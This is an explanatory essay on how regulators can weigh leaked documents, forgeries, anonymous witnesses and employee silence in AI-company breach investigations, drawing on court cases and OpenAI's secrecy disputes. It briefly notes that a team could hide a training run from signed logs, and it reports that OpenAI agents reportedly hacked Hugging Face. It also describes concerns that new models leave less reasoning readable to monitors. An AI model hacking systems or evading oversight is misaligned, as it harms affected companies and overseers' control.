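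A cryptographic hash can reveal changes to any kind of file. It is a short string that a program computes from the file's contents, and changing one letter produces a completely different string. Suppose a company's testing software sends the hash of every report to an outside notary on the day of the test. If an insider later produces a report with the same hash, nobody has altered it since that day. A matching hash does not show that the contents were true. For example, a false report from the faulty software that counted people in swimwear as nudes would also have a matching hash.

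A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, so one that the engineer computed after leaving the company can't rule out earlier changes. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because opening a document and saving it again can change its hash.

Signed logs extend the idea to a series of events. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, and the system signs each entry as it writes it. Anyone who later deletes or rewrites an entry breaks the chain, unless they have the signing key and can rebuild everything that follows, so someone outside the company should regularly receive the latest hash. Even then, a signed log can't reveal an event that the company never logged, and a team could hide a training run by starting it on machines that aren't connected to the log.

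### What an AI-company insider might bring

The engineer's dashboard screenshot comes with no original, no useful metadata and no hash from the time, so it passes none of these checks. It is also very easy to fake, because an ordinary web browser lets a user change the words on a page before taking a screenshot. Nobody will find a trace of editing in the image, since it is a real screenshot of an altered page. CyberBerkut published Satter's report as screen captures too, which removed the metadata.

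An investigator should therefore treat most of what an insider brings as a guide to better records.

| Item | Record to ask for | What may still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat thread | Server export with edits and deletions; other members' copies | Jokes, guesses and conversations elsewhere |
| Evaluation transcript | Original file with the model version, full instructions and scoring code | Faulty scoring, or one bad run picked from hundreds |
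| Training log | Signed log, compared with the data centre's own job records | The log may name a run without showing what data went into it |
| Dashboard | The database behind it | Somebody may have set the status by hand |
| Model output | The saved model, so that others can repeat the request | The model may answer differently each time |

Model outputs need particular care because anyone can type a paragraph and claim that a model wrote it. Software that detects machine-written text doesn't help, because a fake may have been written by a different model. Running the same request on the saved model is a much better test. If the model gives working instructions for a weapon in 30 attempts out of 100, it can do what the insider says, even if her transcript is a forgery. If it never does, she may have lied, or the company may have supplied a later version with better safeguards. The investigator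 needs to establish which version was running on the day in question, and a hash of the model file from that day would settle it.

Language models have also made the size of a leak weaker evidence that it is authentic. In 2011 the IAEA thought the papers about Iran's alleged weapons work were unlikely to be forged because they were so numerous and complex. Today a forger can have a model write a thousand pages of plausible engineering messages in an afternoon, with the same names and project codes throughout. The messages still have to agree with records the forger can't see, such as invoices, door logs and other people's calendars, so investigators should now look for mistakes there.

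### How well people and software spot fakes

People are poor at recognising synthetic pictures and voices. In an online quiz that Microsoft researchers reported in 2025, about 12,500 people made 287,000 judgements about whether an image was real. They were right 62% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found in 2025 that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

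People who often use language models for writing can be very good at recognizing machine-written text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles to five such people, whose majority vote on whether a machine had written each article was wrong only once. But these were whole articles, and a nine-word workplace message gives a reader much less evidence. A human forger could also write such a message without a model.

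Detection software that does well in the laboratory often does badly on fakes from the internet. Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes that people had circulated in 2024 and ran freely available detectors on them. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. All these studies used material from generators that are now old. Fakes from newer generators are probably harder to detect, and a forger can keep trying until the detector finds nothing.

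Even a good detector can't settle the matter by itself. Suppose it flags 90% of fake recordings and 10% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a fake. If an investigator thought there was a 5% chance that a recording was forged, a flag should raise that estimate to about 32%.

1/19 × 9 = 9/19, a probability of about 32%

The recording is still more likely to be genuine than fake, so the flag is a good reason to look for the original file rather than to discard the recording.

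### When the accused calls a real document fake

The more people know about forgeries, the easier it becomes to dismiss a genuine document. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". Macron's campaign staff took advantage of it in 2017, after a leak that included a real email in which a manager wrote that the campaign would have to lay off as many employees as it could after 5 May. According to Jeangène Vilmer, one of Macron's colleagues later explained that the obvious forgeries in the leak had allowed them to pass the email off as a fake.

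Tesla tried something similar in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about a recorded 2016 interview in which he praised the safety of Tesla's self-driving software. Tesla's lawyers replied that he could not remember the details and was a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they had said, and she ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements.

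In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain some support by calling a true story about them misinformation. This worked when people had read about the scandal but not when they had seen it on video. The same tactic might work for AI companies, since most of what an insider could leak is text.

American courts still apply their ordinary test of authenticity, which requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that an item is what the party offering it claims it is. Since 2017 a qualified person has also been able to certify a copy of an electronic file in writing, typically by comparing hashes. The federal committee on evidence rules has drafted a further rule, 901(c), for suspected deepfakes. Under the draft, a party alleging that an item was an AI fabrication would first have to produce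 evidence of fabrication. Only then would the other side have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. A company therefore could not force a whistleblower to prove every screenshot genuine merely by alleging deepfakes.

The committee has held that draft in reserve. In August 2025 it published another proposal, Rule 707, for public comment until February 2026. Rule 707 covers output that everyone agrees a machine produced, such as an automatic score. If nobody called an expert to explain the output, it would have to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The Supreme Court must approve changes to the federal rules, and Congress must then have time to object, so neither text could take effect before December 2027 unless Congress itself acted sooner.

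A regulator can treat a denial sensibly before either rule is in place. A bare statement that a document is fake is weak evidence, because a company has much the same reason to make it whether the document is genuine or not. A specific denial, such as that no such channel existed or that the manager was on leave that day, is stronger evidence because the regulator can check it. An AI company can also usually prove a forgery more easily than Iran could, because it can show from its own servers what the manager really wrote. If it refuses to let even a neutral expert look at them, the regulator may reasonably give its denial less weight.

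Before revealing which documents it has, the regulator should order the company to preserve its chat, training and testing records for the whole period, so that nobody knows which ones to delete. It can then ask whether the company claims that each document was invented, altered or taken out of context. The engineer's employer has so far called her screenshots "misleading", which is a complaint about context and leaves open whether they are real.

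## Anonymous witnesses and leaked papers before international courts

An engineer at an AI company may be willing to talk only if a regulator promises never to tell her employer who she is. The promise might save her career, but it would make it harder for the company to show that she is lying or mistaken. Criminal courts have faced the same conflict for decades, usually with witnesses who feared violence. International courts have also had to decide how much weight to give statements by government ministers, second-hand reports and stolen diplomatic papers.

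### What questioning a witness adds

In cross-examination, one side in a case questions the other side's witness. This is valuable mainly because the accused often knows things an investigator doesn't. The engineer's employer, for example, would know about a channel in which the manager explained that the Lisbon client was only testing the model's safeguards. The employer's lawyer could ask the engineer whether she had access to that channel, and an honest "no" would weaken her account without putting her honesty in question.

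If a witness doesn't testify in court but the accused knows her name, he can still look into her past and motives. If she testifies under a pseudonym, he can question her but may not know what to ask. If she is both absent and anonymous, he can do very little to challenge her evidence.

When a witness is absent, judges also lose the chance to watch her answer questions. This loss is probably less serious than they tend to think. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Questioning is more useful for the facts it brings out, which others can check.

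Suppose that, after hearing a witness's account, an investigator puts the probability of a breach at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that close questioning discredits half of all false accounts and, by bad luck, a tenth of true ones.

if the account survives: 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, a probability of about 64%

if it does not: 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, a probability of about 17%

If nobody can question the witness, the investigator's estimate stays at 50%. Her account is still evidence, but questioning her could have moved the estimate a long way in either direction.

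### The informants in the Kostovski case

In January 1982 three masked men robbed a bank in the Dutch town of Baarn. Two people went separately to the police in The Hague and blamed a group that included Slobodan Kostovski, who had recently escaped from prison. Both refused to let the police reveal their names. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kostovski v. the Netherlands* (1989), one of them repeated the accusation under oath to an examining magistrate, a judge who questions witnesses before a trial. The magistrate did not know the witness's identity. Neither informant appeared in court.

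Kostovski's lawyer sent the magistrate fourteen questions, mostly about how the witness had learned of the robbery, and received answers to two. The answers showed that the witness had not known which street the bank was on. The witness explained that the police had supplied the address and put it in the statement by mistake. The witness had also said that the information came from three of the other suspects, so it was hearsay.

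The Dutch courts convicted Kostovski partly because the two informants' statements supported each other and officials had found the informants believable. A policeman called one informant "completely reliable" because earlier tips had proved correct. Those tips justified a high grade for the source, but they did not show how the informant knew about this robbery. The agreement between the statements was also weak support, because the defence could not find out whether both informants had heard the same boast.

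The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states, ruled unanimously that Kostovski had not had a fair trial. It reasoned that a defendant who does not know his accuser may lack the facts that would show the accuser to be hostile or unreliable. The court accepted that police could use anonymous informants in an investigation, but it objected to a conviction that, as the Dutch government conceded, depended on them "to a decisive extent". The engineer's regulator could draw the same line, by letting an anonymous claim justify opening an inquiry but not serve as the decisive evidence for declaring a breach.

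Later Dutch cases helped define the limits of this rule. In *Doorson* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights accepted evidence from two anonymous witnesses because the defence lawyer had been able to question them in front of a judge and the conviction did not depend mainly on their evidence. A year later, in *Van Mechelen and Others v. The Netherlands*, the court found a trial unfair, by six votes to three, because the convictions rested to a decisive extent on evidence from anonymous police officers.

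### A dead patient and a frightened bystander

In 2011 the court decided two British cases together under the name *Al-Khawaja and Tahery*. Two patients had accused Imad Al-Khawaja, a doctor, of indecently assaulting them while they were under hypnosis. One killed herself before the trial, and the jury heard her statement to the police. The court considered her statement decisive for the charge concerning her, but ruled by fifteen votes to two that the trial had been fair. She had told two friends about the assault soon afterwards, and both testified. The other patient described a very similar assault, and the defence cross-examined her.

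A jury convicted Ali Tahery of stabbing a man who had not seen his attacker. Only one person claimed to have seen Tahery do it, and he was too frightened to testify, so the jury heard his written statement. No other witness supported it as strongly as the friends and the second patient had supported the dead woman's statement. The judge had warned the jury to be careful, but the court ruled unanimously that the warning was not enough.

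The European Court of Human Rights no longer automatically finds a trial unfair when untested evidence was "sole or decisive", meaning that it was the only evidence or was likely to settle the case. It now asks whether there was a good reason for the witness's absence, whether the absent witness's evidence was the sole or decisive basis for the conviction, and whether there were enough safeguards to make up for the defence's disadvantage. *Case of Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015) restated and clarified these three questions.

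The court added that the lack of a good reason for a witness's absence counts heavily against a trial but does not by itself make it unfair. It also looks for safeguards when the evidence was important but not clearly decisive. The more important the untested evidence, the stronger the safeguards must be. Independent support for the absent witness's account makes that account less likely to be decisive and also counts as a safeguard.

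### The Göttingen robbery

In February 2007 two Latvian women told the German police that men had robbed them in their flat in Göttingen. Because the women planned to go home, prosecutors had an investigating judge question them at once. Swiadi Schatschaschwili, one of the suspects, did not yet know about the investigation and had no lawyer. The women returned to Latvia and refused to come back, saying the robbery had traumatised them. The German trial court promised them protection and arranged a video link through a Latvian court, but a Latvian judge cancelled the hearing. The German court then had the women's statements read out and convicted Schatschaschwili.

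There was a good deal of other evidence. He admitted being in the flat. Recorded telephone calls and location data showed that he had jumped from the balcony to chase one of the women, and a GPS receiver placed an accomplice's car nearby. A neighbour and a friend repeated what the women had told them the next day.

The European Court of Human Rights agreed that the German court had good reason to proceed without the women, since it had done all it reasonably could to hear them. But they were the only eyewitnesses to the robbery. The other evidence could show that Schatschaschwili had been there and had chased someone, but not that anyone had taken money by force, so the women's statements were decisive.

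The trial court had weighed the statements carefully, but neither Schatschaschwili nor a lawyer acting for him had ever been able to question the women, even in writing. Under German law the prosecutors could have appointed a lawyer to attend the first interview, and they already had reason to expect that the women would not return. The judges found the trial unfair by nine votes to eight.

The court was deciding whether Schatschaschwili had a fair chance to answer the accusation, not whether he was guilty. Someone estimating the probability of a robbery might well have put it high, given the calls and what the women had told others the next day. Six of the dissenting judges accepted the court's principles but disagreed about the result. Four judges in the majority worried that the three questions would merge into one vague question about whether the trial was fair overall. They would have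 preferred to find a violation whenever the authorities had no good reason for the absence of a witness of some importance.

### Witness L and his living father

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was the first person tried by the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). A protected witness, Dragan Opačić, testified against him as "Witness L" about events at the Trnopolje camp. He said under oath that his father was dead.

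The defence looked into Opačić's story and found his father alive. The prosecution's investigator confirmed that the man was Opačić's father and that another man was his brother, and Opačić admitted he had lied. According to the ICTY's *Tadic case* (1996), the Prosecutor said in October 1996 that Opačić had also lied about Tadić's part in some of the crimes, and stopped relying on him.

What had happened to Opačić's father had no direct bearing on what Tadić did at the camp, but it was easier to check than an event in a closed camp four years earlier. The defence could look for the father only because it knew Opačić's name. If Opačić had remained anonymous to the defence, questioning alone might never have exposed his lie.

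Opačić claimed that the Bosnian authorities had trained him to testify against Tadić. The ICTY judges responded with the *Order for the Prosecution to investigate the false testimony of Dragan Opacic* (1996). According to IWPR's *False Witness 'L' Goes Back To Sarajevo*, the Prosecutor, Louise Arbour, found nothing to support the claim and some reason to think it false, and she decided not to prosecute him for false testimony. The ICTY said in a press release about his transcript that a Bosnian court had convicted him as a minor and had published neither the proceedings nor its decision.

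Like Curveball's confession, Opačić's explanation came from an admitted liar and needed checking. But the prosecution had first heard of him through the Bosnian police, so it had reason to re-examine any other witness the police had supplied. It had much less reason to doubt witnesses it had found independently. The judges convicted Tadić on other evidence in May 1997.

### Lubanga's intermediaries

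The prosecution in Thomas Lubanga's trial had a similar problem on a larger scale. Lubanga led an armed group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and was charged with using children under 15 as soldiers. His trial was the first at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. Investigators could not move safely around the region, so they relied on intermediaries, local people who found witnesses and stayed in touch with them.

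The first witness testified in January 2009 that he had been a child soldier, then withdrew his account the same day, saying an aid organisation had told him what to say. He later returned to court and again testified that he had been one. The defence argued that intermediaries had coached several witnesses. In 2010 the judges ordered the prosecution to tell the defence one intermediary's identity, and temporarily halted the trial when it did not comply.

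In *Prosecutor v. Lubanga* (2012), the judges concluded that they could not rely on nine witnesses who had described themselves as former child soldiers. The judges thought that three intermediaries might have persuaded or helped witnesses to lie, though the evidence was stronger against some than others. They also criticised the prosecution for handing over so much of its investigation to intermediaries it barely supervised. Witnesses who knew the same intermediary could give matching accounts because he had told them what to say.

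Lubanga was still convicted, because other witnesses supported the charge and videos showed soldiers who looked clearly younger than 15. The judges could see this without knowing the children's names. An AI whistleblower may also reach a regulator through a campaign group, a lawyer or a journalist. Most of these intermediaries are honest, but the regulator should ask what they said to her, whether they paid her expenses, and whether they helped write her statement.

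### Testimony in disputes between states

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, hears disputes between states and relies mostly on documents. It accepts almost anything the parties file in time, then decides how much weight to give each item. It has no jury to protect from misleading evidence, and neither side faces prison.

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels trying to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, and for laying mines in Nicaraguan waters. The United States refused to take part in the main hearings, so no American lawyer cross-examined Nicaragua's witnesses, although the judges questioned them.

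In its *Nicaragua* judgment (1986), the court gave little weight to what witnesses knew only from others, and did not treat their opinions about what had probably happened as evidence. Because it expected ministers to avoid saying anything that could harm their own country's case, it felt safest relying on the parts of their testimony that went against their government's interests or that nobody disputed. It treated officials' public statements similarly, and said that acknowledging an unfavourable fact could amount to an admission. The court also warned that many press reports may come from one source, and are then worth no more than that source. American analysts later overlooked this when they assessed Curveball's claims.

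David MacMichael, a former CIA analyst, testified for Nicaragua that he knew of no significant arms traffic from there to rebels in El Salvador after early 1981. Under close questioning by Judge Stephen Schwebel, an American, he accepted that Nicaragua's government had been involved in supplying arms before then. The concession hurt the side that had called him, so he had no obvious reason to invent it. The court found that some arms had passed through Nicaragua until the early months of 1981 but did not find enough evidence that the government was responsible. MacMichael was a former American official drawing conclusions from intelligence, so his concession could not count as an admission by Nicaragua.

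The court followed the same approach in *Armed Activities* (2005), in which the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of invading it and plundering its resources. It said it would be cautious about material that came from a single source or was prepared specially for the case. It preferred records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. It also paid particular attention to evidence from an inquiry under Judge David Porter, who had questioned people involved in the events. Uganda had set up the inquiry itself, so its findings against Ugandan soldiers were hard to dismiss as enemy propaganda.

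The court held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' looting but did not find that the looting was government policy. It also found that Congo had not proved that Ugandan troops took part in an airborne attack on the Kitona military base. A regulator could treat an AI company's internal investigation similarly. If the company's investigators interviewed staff and found that somebody had delivered a prohibited model, that finding would deserve more weight than a report clearing the company.

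### Leaked cables and stolen evidence

In November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables, which are confidential messages between embassies and Washington. Lawyers soon tried to use them in court. As with company papers in American courts, a ruling that a cable was admissible did not settle how much weight it should get.

In January 2011 the Special Court for Sierra Leone allowed Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, to add two leaked cables to his defence. He hoped they would show that his prosecution was political. The court convicted him the next year. In 2015 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon refused to admit leaked cables that defence lawyers offered, because the lawyers had not sufficiently shown that the cables were authentic and accurate.

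In *Bancoult (No 3)* (2018), the British Supreme Court considered a 2009 cable that described a British official telling American diplomats that a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands would make it hard for the islanders to return. A lower court had excluded the cable because a treaty protects embassy archives. The Supreme Court held that it was admissible because nobody had shown that it came from the embassy's archive, but a majority found that admitting it would not have changed the result.

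In a dispute between the oil company ConocoPhillips and Venezuela, arbitrators decided in 2013 that Venezuela had not negotiated in good faith over compensation. Venezuela then produced American diplomatic cables that described its conduct in the negotiations more favourably. In 2014 two of the three arbitrators ruled that they had no power to reopen the decision. The third, Georges Abi-Saab, dissented forcefully, arguing that the cables undermined the 2013 decision. The majority did not say that the cables were false or useless, so their ruling does not show how much weight the cables deserved. An AI regulator should decide in advance how someone can ask it to reopen a finding when new documents appear.

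Even a genuine cable is usually a diplomat's note of what someone else said, so it is secondhand evidence, like the engineer's report of what her team lead told her about the client, and has the same weakness.

How a party obtained evidence can also matter. In 1946 the Royal Navy swept mines from Albanian waters without permission, partly to collect evidence. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, but it did not exclude the evidence. In *Methanex* (2005), arbitrators refused to admit papers that the company's side had obtained by searching a lobby group's rubbish. In *Caratube* (2015), hackers had put Kazakhstan's documents online, and arbitrators admitted them except for confidential exchanges with lawyers.

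These rulings don't establish a single rule, but courts seem more willing to admit leaked papers when the party using them did not steal them. Excluding leaked papers discourages theft, but it can also leave judges with a picture of the facts that everyone outside the courtroom can see is false. A sensible rule for an AI regulator would be to accept leaked company papers for examination, protect lawyers' advice and dangerous technical details, and refuse papers that its own staff had encouraged someone to steal.

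### Safeguards for judging an AI breach

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people charged with a criminal offence the right to question witnesses. It does not automatically bind a body that checks whether a state or a company has crossed a red line. But the European Court of Human Rights decides for itself what counts as a criminal charge, and in *Menarini* (2011) it treated a large Italian competition fine as one. A European authority that wants to fine an AI company up to 7% of its turnover should expect the company to claim some Article 6 rights, though the court applies them less strictly to regulatory penalties than to ordinary crimes. Even a body that Article 6 does not bind should test its witnesses, because it could otherwise accuse an innocent company.

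The body should know who the engineer is even if the company does not, unlike the Dutch magistrates, who did not know the witness's name. At least one of its decision-makers should question her directly, whereas the trial judges never heard either informant. It should hold the first interview before she has read press reports or talked to other witnesses, and record it on video. If she may move abroad or stop cooperating, somebody should put the company's side to her at that interview.

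The company could submit written questions, and the body could give reasons for refusing to put any particular one to her. The body could also appoint an independent lawyer to learn her name, investigate her motives and question her on the company's behalf. British courts use such lawyers, called special advocates, in cases involving secret intelligence. Once the lawyer has seen the secret evidence, he generally can't discuss it with the people who know most about the facts, which is a serious weakness. The company might know at once that "the client" was a testing firm, but the lawyer wouldn't know to ask.

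Anonymity is hard to preserve in a small technical team. If only six people could see the dashboard, a precise question about it may identify the engineer. The safest course is often to use her evidence to decide which records to demand, then base the finding on those records. If the delivery log, the client's invoice and a model test all show that the company supplied the model, the body may not need to rely on her word, and she has less reason to fear exposure.

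The body should not declare a breach if the sole or decisive evidence comes from a witness whom nobody acting for the company has been able to question. Its decision should state which conclusions depend on that witness's evidence and what supports each one. A company could exploit this rule by frightening witnesses or hiding records, so the body should be able to draw conclusions from such obstruction, but only if it can show that the company was responsible and that an innocent explanation is unlikely.

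## OpenAI's secrecy agreements and what employees' silence shows

Companies seldom need to frighten employees into silence, because most have already signed a contract, which may include a nondisclosure agreement, a non-disparagement agreement, or both. A nondisclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal specified information, whether or not it makes the company look bad. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it relies only on public facts. A former engineer who signed only a nondisclosure agreement can tell a reporter that her old employer is reckless, but not which test results convinced her. If she signed only a non-disparagement agreement, she can describe anything that isn't confidential, as long as she doesn't criticize the company.

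OpenAI asked departing employees for both promises. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, and *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reconstructs what happened. People who signed promised never to criticise OpenAI or do anything that might harm its finances or reputation. People who refused, or who later broke the promise, risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

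The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for concerns about AI safety who had recently left, and quoted public explanations from two of them. OpenAI had reportedly fired two others for leaking. The rest may have had nothing to complain about, or they may have kept quiet to protect their savings.

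### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly on forecasts. When he announced his resignation in April 2024, he did not mention the exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign it, and that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put the equity's value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

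A sacrifice on that scale is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he knew any particular secret, because he wrote that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI and wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

The day after Vox published its article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known that the agreements allowed it. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the provisions. Its evidence included company papers he had signed, though his signature doesn't prove that he read every clause.

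OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and to release people who had already signed, unless the non-disparagement obligation was mutual. If the memo was accurate, OpenAI had never carried out its threat to cancel vested units. But a threat can keep people quiet for years without being carried out, and the people who received this one could not have known that OpenAI would back down.

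The reversal did not allow anyone to reveal confidential information. Kokotajlo pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

### A warning with few details

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from telling the public what they knew. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting channels and tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

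The last request is the hardest to grant, because a company has legitimate secrets and a disclosure that one employee thinks necessary may give a competitor or a hostile state valuable information. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that its staff already had an anonymous hotline.

Seven people signed the letter by name and six signed anonymously. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. The only current employee who signed by name worked at Google DeepMind. This is what one would expect if people at OpenAI were afraid, though some of the four may have just disliked publicity.

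Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The complaint was fair, but public vagueness is weak evidence either way. Honest people who know something damaging will be vague if a contract forbids them to describe it, and so will people who have only a bad feeling. A regulator can learn more by questioning the same people privately, where the law often lets them talk, and anyone who is still vague there probably has little to report.

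### What a secrecy contract cannot forbid

The clearest American limit on secrecy agreements is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates the sale of shares and other investments. Since 2011 the rule has barred anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The rule exempts certain information covered by lawyers' duties to their clients.

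A company can break this rule without silencing anybody. In 2015 the engineering firm KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not know of any witness the warning had silenced.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged employees from warning regulators. They said, among other things, that the agreements required employees to get OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Five senators wrote to Altman that month asking him to confirm that such terms were gone. The SEC has announced no action on the complaint, and its claims remain unproven.

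Rule 21F-17 covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. An engineer whose employer supplied a prohibited image generator could use it to report that the company had lied to investors about the product, but it would not protect an interview with a newspaper. Other laws fill some of the gaps. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The National Labor Relations Act lets most employees below management discuss their working conditions. Courts can also compel testimony despite a contract, as the Mississippi court did with Jeffrey Wigand, and they generally refuse to enforce a promise to conceal a crime. (Whistleblower statutes add protections of their own.)

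These limits mostly protect reports of illegal conduct to officials. They offer much less protection to someone who wants to warn the public about something dangerous but lawful, the situation the signatories of the 2024 letter described. An unenforceable clause can also deter people, because most employees won't know it is unenforceable without paying for legal advice.

### The dismissals of October 2026

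Two years later, the dispute was about contact with outside safety researchers. OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so investigators can read it afterwards. The three had raised concerns inside the company that new model designs would leave less of this reasoning to read.

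Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of both sides. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team suspected the three researchers of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their chats with him on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

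OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had acknowledged. They also said that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI encourages highly critical debate and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

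The researchers say they have never given OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring.

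Balesni had drafted a proposal for AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for whistleblowers, reports that he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

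Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, that she opened one sensitive message by mistake, and that she reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to understand what Wang did wrong.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Nobody has published evidence that he or any of the three was its source.

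### What OpenAI and the researchers have left unsettled

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policy they broke. It may have good reasons, since publishing the details could repeat the leak and employers usually keep personnel matters private. But it could give the three a written explanation privately, and they say it never has.

The use of disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If 60% of leakers and 50% of innocent safety researchers used it, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2. The setting also deleted messages that might have cleared the people accused.

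Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI rarely enforces, and OpenAI may have enforced it because it was tired of their criticism. The best test would be to compare their treatment with that of employees who used Signal in the same way but had not criticised the company. OpenAI could do this from its disciplinary records. The researchers could also publish any written authorisation they still have.

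In an earlier, similar case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Repeated dismissals over alleged leaks are about as consistent with a company that has a real leak problem as with one that punishes contact with outsiders.

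Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, and wanted answers by 13 November. No reply from OpenAI appears to be public.

### How much silence should reassure

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute, but if he is right, the lack of complaints from OpenAI employees has become less informative.

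Suppose 50 people know that a company has crossed a red line, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If fear lowers each person's chance to 1%, silence becomes much more likely.

chance of silence at 5% each: 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.08, or about 8%

chance of silence at 1% each: 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61, or about 61%

Suppose a regulator starts with a 20% probability of a breach, or odds of 1 to 4, and then hears nothing. If false reports are rare enough to ignore, silence is certain when there was no breach, so the figures above are also the likelihood ratios.

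if people speak fairly freely: 1/4 × 0.08 = 0.02, a probability of about 2%

if they are afraid: 1/4 × 0.61 = 0.15, a probability of about 13%

Employees' silence should make the regulator almost sure that the first company did not cross the red line, but it should barely change the regulator's mind about the second. A casual observer would see no difference between the two companies.

The calculation assumes that the 50 people decide independently, which is doubtful. They work under the same managers and contracts and hear about the same dismissals. Suppose there is an even chance that the company is relaxed, so that each person has a 10% chance of reporting, and an even chance that it is so intimidating that nobody ever would. The average is still 5%, but the chance of silence is now about 50%:

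0.5 × 0.9⁵⁰ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50

People may also keep quiet because each expects someone else to speak. Once one person has spoken, as Kokotajlo did, a second report is more likely, but such an example doesn't make anyone more likely to speak first.

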